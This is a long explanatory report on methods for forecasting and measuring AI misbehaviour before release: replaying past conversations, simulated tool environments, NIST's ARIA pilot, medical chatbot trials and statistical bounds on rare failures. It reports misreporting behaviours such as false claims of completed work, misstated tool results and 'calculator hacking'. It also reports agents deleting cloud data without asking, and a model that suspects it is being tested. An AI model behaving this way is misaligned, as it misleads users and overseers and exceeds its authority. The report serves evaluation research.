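To predict rates in real use from the hard prompts, the team assumed that log q = α log x + β, where x is the failure rate on the prompts and q is the rate in real use. It estimated α and β separately for each category from the three earlier models. Three points are few for fitting a line, so this method was not a demanding comparison for the simulation. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in 6 of the 9 categories. If neither method were better, an advantage at least as large as the one observed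 would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.047).

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. They therefore caution against treating the corrected result as confirmatory. The forecasts made before release showed no statistically significant advantage over the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

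The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast across all 20 categories. The results did not support this. Simulation came closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

For a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, the score in each category is

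−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. When rates are this small, the score depends mostly on common behaviours: a forecast that is too low by half costs 100 times as much for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 responses as for one that occurs 3 times. Three categories therefore settled the result. The simulation's success with misstated tool results almost exactly offset its failure with invented facts, and its failure with the browser calculator tipped the balance against it. The other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

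A result that depends on so few categories is fragile. The registered analysis listed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting the error moved p from 0.20 to 0.66. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, that its grader for invented facts has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. The test is better read as failing to show an advantage than as proving there is none.

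Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast did. But this comparison selects categories with hindsight, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11.

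Before release, a developer has only forecasts of the new model's rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. Five of those categories moved in the forecast direction. The other three (harassment, invented facts and the browser calculator) were forecast to fall but rose, which is the dangerous kind of error for a release decision.

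Still, someone who always predicts no change will never warn that a problem is getting worse. False statements about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses. A developer would want to know about that increase before release, and the simulation forecast it almost exactly.

### Where the errors came from

In the worst miss, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team reports that its audit of simulated responses would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is retrospective and covers only one fairly common behaviour.

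For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance can't explain the gap, because in a replay of roughly 200,000 conversations, the forecast corresponds to three or four flagged responses and the real rate to about 70.

Either the replay differed from the live product, or people's conversations with GPT-5.4 differed from those with GPT-5.2. To separate the two, the team waited until after release and had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Call the original forecast A, the rate in this second replay B, and the real rate C. Then

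A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B come from the same model in the same replay environment, so A/B measures the effect of the change in conversations. B and C come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so B/C measures the effect of the replay environment. The two errors can cancel out and make the forecast look perfect, as when A/B is one half and B/C is 2.

The change in conversations caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category, so at least an eightfold error in the calculator forecast must have come from the replay environment. The team suspects that this environment generated responses with different software from the live product, and has since fixed this.

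Williams and colleagues find this encouraging because engineers can make a replay more realistic but can't control what users ask next month. But nobody can measure B or C until the model is in use. Before release, a developer can measure the replay error only for the previous model and hope that the new model's is similar. Calculator hacking gives reason to doubt that it will be, because a fault that depends on one tool can grow or shrink with small changes to how the replay handles that tool.

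Rates also drift during a model's deployment. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the product's instructions in that time. The team sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from a period of about seven weeks ending on 31 January, and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have worked better. Drift also limits the check on GPT-5.4, which covered only two weeks, starting a week after release.

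### Rehearsing with tools

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot. If a developer gives an unreleased coding agent access to live systems, the agent may delete files that the test was meant to protect. Without that access, the agent will get error messages where the old agent got results, and its behaviour will change.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by having another language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, GPT-5.4 generated a simulated reply.

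Models are bad at inventing a computer's output from nothing, so the team gave the imitator material to work from. It could consult the original session and repeat the output of an identical command, including any temporary fault. It could run commands in an isolated container that held a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up replies to similar commands in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

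To test how realistic the simulations were, the team gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A near-perfect score shows only that this judge could not tell the endings apart, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the imitator and the judge in turn. As a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The replays produced misbehaviour at rates similar to those in the real sessions, as forecasting requires.

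Realism seems to have declined since. According to OpenAI, the simulated ending won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both cases, so a better judge may explain the drop. Another possible reason is that the original session becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's. If so, the method will work worst for models that differ most from their predecessors, where forecasts are most needed.

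### What OpenAI has done with the method since

OpenAI had already replayed conversations before releasing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and it has continued to do so. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work in ChatGPT than with GPT-5.5, and 10% less concealed uncertainty. OpenAI tested each category at a threshold of p = 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

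The same system card was the natural place to report how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts were, but OpenAI wrote that it could not validate them fairly because it had changed its simulation pipeline too much since making them. Changing the pipeline was reasonable, but the case for this method depends largely on checking forecasts afterwards, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI did check its forecast for coding inside the company. In the replay, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI then monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size.

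OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at this level of severity or above, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for Sol. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 69%, if the flags are independent. Astra also said far more often than the models in the original sessions that it suspected it was being tested, so it is unclear whether it would behave as well in real work. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

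As of early October 2026, no other developer appears to have published forecasts made this way, and no outside group appears to have repeated the main study. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it exactly, since OpenAI's conversation logs are private.

### A version for outsiders

WildChat partly gets around this problem. Its makers collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

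The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. They were right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

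In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give a better idea of the spread. Using a slightly different set of models, they found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too imprecise for a regulator to use in setting a limit.

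The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is to be expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They could compare the resulting ranking for 11 of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure how well a model avoids common faults. If they are right, the agreement is weak evidence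 about rare and serious misconduct.

OpenAI could measure the error in the WildChat forecasts because it had the real deployment rates. An outside auditor would have the forecast but no real rates to check it against. Nobody outside another company knows whether the errors would be larger for that company's models, and WildChat's users, who chose to try a free ChatGPT service, may not resemble its customers.

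### Conversations missing from the sample

The main study covers only the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's models, and only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

The pharmacy chain's help line would probably run through the API, so its conversations would not be in the sample. None of the 20 categories covers a wrong dose given in good faith. The chain could use the method itself if it had kept its old conversations, but a chain opening its first help line would have none to replay. If the chain replayed 20,000 past questions about doses and a pharmacist found 20 dangerous answers, it could expect about 500 dangerous answers a year from 500,000 such questions. Sampling error alone gives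 a range of roughly 300 to 770, and the chain would also have to allow for differences between the replay and the live help line.

Old conversations also can't contain requests that only a new model makes possible. For example, people rarely ask an assistant to book a holiday until it can pay for one. Williams and colleagues say that their results, which come from successive models in one series, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A sample this size is also too small to detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

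Each replay stops after one response. The team tried continuing for several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is plausible for hate or violence, which a single response can contain, but less so for harms that build up over a long conversation, such as encouraging a user's delusions or making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot. In a replay, the new model takes over a conversation that the old model conducted. If the old model had been gently disagreeing with a deluded user for an hour, the new one starts from a better position than it might have reached by itself.

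GPT-5.4's results are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. The forecast rate for emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. For reinforcing delusions and similar beliefs, the forecast was 3.1 and the real rate was 5.2. But 8 of the 11 forecasts for harmful content were too low, including several for behaviour that needs only one response, so something else in the replay may be the cause.

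## The view that safety must be measured with the people who use the system

A replay can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer about a medicine, but not whether the customer believed it or took the dose. Some researchers think the customer's response is too important to assume. They argue that harm comes from the model, the product, the user and the setting together, so no test of the model alone can measure it.

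The idea is older than language models. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a property of a whole system, because parts that each work as designed can still combine to cause an accident. Suppose a father asks the pharmacy chain's help line how much of a painkiller to give for a fever, and doesn't mention that the patient is four years old. The model gives the correct adult dose, and the filter lets the answer through because nothing in it is false. The father gives exactly that dose, which is several times the right amount for the child. A tester who examined the model and the filter separately would find no fault in either, because the fault is that the product has no step for getting the patient's age.

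Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, applied the same idea to AI in 2024, arguing that safety is not a property of a model. For example, a thief could misuse a model by requesting a polite email that asks a customer to confirm her bank details, but her bank could request the same email. A grader who sees only the text can't tell whether it will do harm, because that depends on who sends it and to whom.

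Weidinger and colleagues turned this view into a plan for testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). According to the summary in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the plan adds two layers to the usual capability tests, one for people's interaction with the system and one for its wider social effects. For the help line, a capability test would check whether the model gives the right dose. An interaction test would check whether customers supply the necessary facts and understand the reply. To study social effects, a researcher might ask whether customers stop talking to pharmacists, who used to catch other mistakes as well.

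Most existing tests cover only the first layer. Those that involve people or longer conversations often assume the user is malicious, according to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). The father in the example is not an attacker, so these tests can easily miss his kind of question too.

### NIST's pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot called ARIA 0.1, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing in three scenarios.

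The scenarios use harmless subjects to represent serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, and the spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it has to respect the user's diet, which stands in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder involves planning a trip and tests whether the application confidently states falsehoods. An application breaks the rules if it reveals what it should hold back, but also if it withholds content the user should get. An application that refused every request would therefore fail, whereas it could pass many of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed.

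NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, an engineer sends a fixed list of prompts. The list for Meal Planner has eight, starting with a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July and then adding conditions such as a nut allergy or a budget of $50.
- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to describe the drive from San Diego to Honolulu.
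- In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal that suits their own diet. They chat until they have what they need and then fill in a questionnaire.

Greenberg and colleagues report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations. Even when the subject was television plots, annotators often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. They could not determine the answer in 111 of the 741 judgements that NIST (2025) records in an initial set of labels.

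### How the index combines the levels

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index puts every label and questionnaire answer on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. It averages the answers to each question and then averages the questions, using medians for some of the field-test data. This gives each level a score from the annotators and gives the two levels that involve people a second score from the testers. Where a level has two scores, the index averages them. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

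For the travel application, the red-teaming score was 2.88, the average of the annotators' score (3.52) and the red teamers' own score (2.24). The model testing score was 0.72 and the field testing score was 2.36. The overall score is 2.88, the highest of the three.

| Level | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
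| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task. A different level set the overall score in each column. The travel and TV applications looked less risky when tested with fixed prompts than with people, but the meal application looked much more risky. A developer therefore couldn't correct model-test scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

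Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal application's result. The field testers may have missed faults that the annotators saw, the model may perform badly on scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Taking the highest score across the three levels stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another, but it makes the small-sample problem worse, because the highest of three uncertain numbers tends to be too high. The published scores have no margins of error, so some of the disagreement between levels may be due to chance.

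The TV application's results raise a problem with relying on users to report failures. The field testers' score for having seen spoilers was 0, the lowest possible, but the annotators who read those conversations gave a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Some of that difference may come from the application withholding permitted information, which the question about spoilers didn't cover. But the testers may also have missed some failures. This would be worse with medical advice, because a customer who asks for a dose she doesn't know would struggle to recognise a wrong one.

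The pilot also provides little evidence about what people do with an answer. The questionnaire included a question about how likely the testers were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the index left it out. The index measures whether the answers were sound and useful, so it covers only part of the second layer and none of the third. In the pilot, NIST decided which questions measured which quality after testing. It plans to decide this earlier in future and to add measures of uncertainty. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for other organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

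### The medical-advice trial

A randomised trial gives much firmer evidence of the difference users make. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

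Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. Three groups had help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

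When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, so a little under half of its responses included one.

The transcripts show information getting lost in both directions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

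Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The gap is much smaller for the decision about what to do, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases. That was statistically indistinguishable from the control group, so the trial didn't find that the chatbots made people's decisions better or worse. But the control group was 1.57 times as likely as chatbot users to identify the more serious conditions on the doctors' lists, which is still some reason for concern.

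Medical training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### What a better benchmark could have shown

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, by Raman and colleagues, reanalyses the medical-advice trial to explain the 61-percentage-point gap between 95% and 34%. It removes the benchmark's unrealistic assumptions one at a time.

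| Condition | Relevant condition named | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a complete description written by doctors | 95% | |
| The model gets one message in a patient's own words | 83% | 12 |
| The model and the patient have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

In their notation, R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in deployment, and Γ_a is the change that comes from dropping assumption a:

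R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Here the three changes are −12, −19 and −30, which add up to −61.

Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions, because a researcher can test them with conversations alone. If patients' messages differ from the doctors' descriptions, a sample of real messages will show it, and the benchmark's makers can replace their prompts with messages like those. The third assumption, that the model's answer is the final decision, is an outcome assumption. Testing it requires a study of people's behaviour, because conversations can't show what a patient decides after closing the chat window.

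A better benchmark could therefore have closed about half the gap by predicting 64% instead of 95%. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot would have had a more accurate forecast, though patients would have been no better off. Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does, should capture much of the same half, since the replays contain people's own words, but it can't capture the other half.

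The split into 12 and 19 points depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Raman and colleagues had first turned the doctors' complete descriptions into conversations. A model that already has all the facts has little to ask about, so performance might have fallen only to 90%. Switching to patients' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. The conversation would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the wording for 26 instead of 12, although the total would still be 31. Raman and colleagues accept this, and intend the figures as a rough guide to which assumption to test first.

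The split into halves has the same problem if it is read as a statement about causes. Patients gave a correct final answer about 53% as often as a correct suggestion came up in conversation (34 divided by 64). If the same ratio had held for the doctors' version, letting patients decide would have cut 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points, and only 16 points would be due to wording and conversation. The claim about what a better benchmark could have predicted still holds, because a benchmark can only correct the task assumptions.

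The 64% is also uncertain. In the transcripts, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. Using the average of about 69% would change the split from 31 and 30 points to roughly 26 and 35. This is one trial with ten scenarios, so Raman and colleagues don't expect the numbers to hold for other products.

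### Health workers in Nigeria

The trial's participants were pretending to be ill. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The staff were community health workers, who had about three years of training according to *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). For each patient, a health worker drafted a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan.

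Abaluck and colleagues compared the plans before and after the comments in several ways. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, assessed both versions without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests showed whether patients had certain common conditions. Academic physicians reviewed some of the written notes afterwards.

The results depended on who was judging. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. The academic reviewers, who saw only notes, preferred the assisted plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Abaluck and colleagues report that the model's comments led to fewer negative malaria tests, which is a saving, but more negative tests for urinary tract infections and anaemia. The tests did not detect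 significantly more cases of disease.

Raman and colleagues use this study to illustrate a different outcome assumption, that a plan experts or users like is also better for the patient. They summarize the study as showing that the model did not help health workers direct tests to the right patients, which is a little harsher than the mixed laboratory results justify. Their main point still holds, because the study's researchers would have reported a success if they had looked only at user satisfaction and a review of the notes.

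This problem affects the second view as well as the first. Like the academic reviewers, a grader that reads a model's response judges the text without seeing the patient, even when the text comes from real use.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the medical studies, testing the model alone made it look more useful than it was. Testing a model alone for dangerous abilities would similarly make it look more dangerous than it is, because a correct protocol may be of little use to a novice who can't handle the equipment.

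Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out biology laboratory work, some with language models from mid-2025 and some without. Each group had about 77 people. Four of those with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

Numbers this small can't rule out a substantial effect. With groups of that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raises completion from 6.6% to about 22%. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model's effect could therefore be anything from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers made this estimate after seeing the results,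 which is another reason for caution.

The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. It provides no evidence about experienced biologists, who might make better use of the same answers.

The third view has limits, because a test of the model alone can sometimes establish that one step towards harm is missing. If a model reliably refused to give any dangerous instructions, however people asked, a developer would not need a trial to find out how well novices follow them. Such a test is much less informative when the model does answer and the outcome depends on what the person does next, as with most medical advice.

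### Cost, speed and the limits of a safe experiment

Critics of this view can fairly say that a trial with people takes months and a budget, compared with hours for a benchmark. But the cost varies widely. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The doctors' time and the software would add to that, but a large AI company could easily afford it. A study that needs a laboratory or on-site physicians costs far more.

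Raman and colleagues reply that a developer doesn't have to run a full trial every time. They propose that benchmark makers publish a card with each test, stating who wrote the prompts, whether the prompts contain all the necessary facts, whether the test includes a conversation, and whether the model's answer counts as the decision. A hospital could compare the card with its own plans, test the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations, and fix what it could. It would save expensive studies of behaviour for the outcome assumptions that matter most and that earlier research hasn't settled. The pharmacy chain might collect 200 real questions about doses, find that most leave out the patient's age, and fix that before paying for a trial. The proposal is sensible, but Raman and colleagues haven't yet shown that the cards improve anyone's decisions.

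Speed is a harder problem. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published the results 16 months later, in February 2026. By then OpenAI had moved on from GPT-4o to its GPT-5 series. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too. Some of their findings probably still apply, because patients still won't know which symptoms matter. But a newer model might be much better at asking about them, which would recover some of the loss. The figure of 34% is therefore a poor estimate for a chatbot released this year. A developer could get a current estimate by giving the same scenarios to new participants. Most of the 16 months went on analysis and publication, which needn't delay an internal decision.

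Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can't give a frightened patient bad advice to see whether she follows it. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios for this reason, and acknowledge that their participants felt none of the urgency or stress of someone with life-threatening symptoms. NIST used television plots in place of dangerous secrets. People may behave differently with such substitutes, for example by taking less care over an imaginary headache than a real one.

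The Nigerian study avoided this problem by having a physician examine and treat each patient. The researchers could then observe the model's effect on the health worker's plan without leaving the patient to depend on that plan. But because of this safeguard, they couldn't observe what would have happened to patients without the physician, which is the situation health workers usually face where there are few doctors.

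### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate the patient. This would answer several of the objections, because a developer could run thousands of conversations in a day without putting anyone at risk. After their main trial, Bean and colleagues gave one model a scenario and told it to act as the patient, ask another model for help and then answer the same two questions as the human participants. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each of the ten scenarios with each of the three chatbots.

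The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their choices of what to do also varied much less than those of real people given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

A simulation that was always too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios would cause problems. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line for each chatbot to the simulated and human scores across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too, on average. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulation had no predictive value. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing what to do, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.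 With only ten scenarios per chatbot the estimates are imprecise, but even the upper end of each interval is well below 1.

The likely reason is that a language model playing a patient has too much medical knowledge. It can identify the important symptoms, so it mentions them, and it can recognise the best suggestion. Real users lost information at both of these points.

The experiment tested only one simple way of imitating patients. Developers might do better by training a simulator on transcripts of real patients, who write vague first messages and forget details. They would still have to check the simulator against real people before relying on it, and again when a new chatbot changed how people talk to chatbots. Simulated users could then reduce the number of human trials, but the evidence so far doesn't support replacing those trials entirely.

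Ordinary benchmark questions were no better at predicting how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same medical conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

### The size of the sample

Human trials are large enough to measure common failures. With 600 responses in a group, the margin of error on a result of 34% is about 4 percentage points. That margin applies only to the ten scenarios tested. More responses to the same scenarios add little information about the other medical questions people ask, just as rewording the same question adds little to a benchmark.

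A trial with users can easily miss rare harms. The three chatbot groups in the medical trial held 1,800 conversations in total. If a chatbot caused a serious injury once in every 10,000 conversations, there would be about an 84% chance that no injuries would occur in a trial of that size. On a service with a million such conversations a year, the same rate would mean 100 serious injuries a year.

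## The view that grave failures call for an argument, because no test is large enough

Suppose 1,800 patients each consult a medical chatbot once and none suffers a serious injury. The true injury rate may still be above zero, and researchers can calculate how high it might be.

If each conversation has a chance p of a failure, and the conversations are independent, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

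(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For the 1,800 patients, the bound is 1 in 600. A model that passes 1,000 prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in every million conversations. The real rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

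Some researchers therefore ask developers for a safety case, an argument in which test scores are only one kind of evidence. The idea comes from engineers who faced the same problem with aircraft and power stations.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

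In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

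Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) used the zero-failure formula to make a similar calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to make the same claim about them.

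Engineers have tried two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In a program Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it reduces the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running.

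The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is doubtful. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that inputs hard for one team's program are often hard for another's.

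The pharmacy chain would make the same mistake if it multiplied the failure rates of its model and its filter. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions about doses, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers on a standard test. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. But the filter may fail on the same questions as the model, and if it misses every dangerous answer the model gives, the combined rate is still 1 in 1,000. To find the actual rate, the chain would have to measure how often both fail together, which again takes a very large test.

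### Language models are easier to test than aircraft

A flight-control program has to run for an hour to produce an hour of evidence, but a developer can send a language model thousands of prompts at once. Butler and Finelli recognised that the speed of testing matters. If a system receives one input a month in use and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing to their aircraft standard takes 16 days.

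Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory thinks engineers should measure reliability where they can. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

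Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise deny ever setting a fixed limit on what engineers can show by testing. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, although other writers often credit them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

The claim that no test is large enough is too strong if it covers every rare failure. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT already covered about 1.3 million conversations, and a large developer could cover 3 million. But as large tests become easier to run, other sources of doubt matter more. Littlewood and Strigini mention the software that runs the tests and the method of deciding whether each result is correct. For a language model, that method is the grader. A grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 60,000 of 3 million acceptable responses, and people would have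 to read all 60,000 to establish that the run contained no failures. If the grader can't recognise some kind of failure, even 3 million passes put no upper bound on how often that failure occurs.

The formula also holds only if the test conversations resemble those in use. Three million ordinary conversations may not include one person who spends a month trying to get help with a weapon. The result also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a repair can introduce a worse fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one. Retraining a language model raises the same problem, and developers do it every few months.

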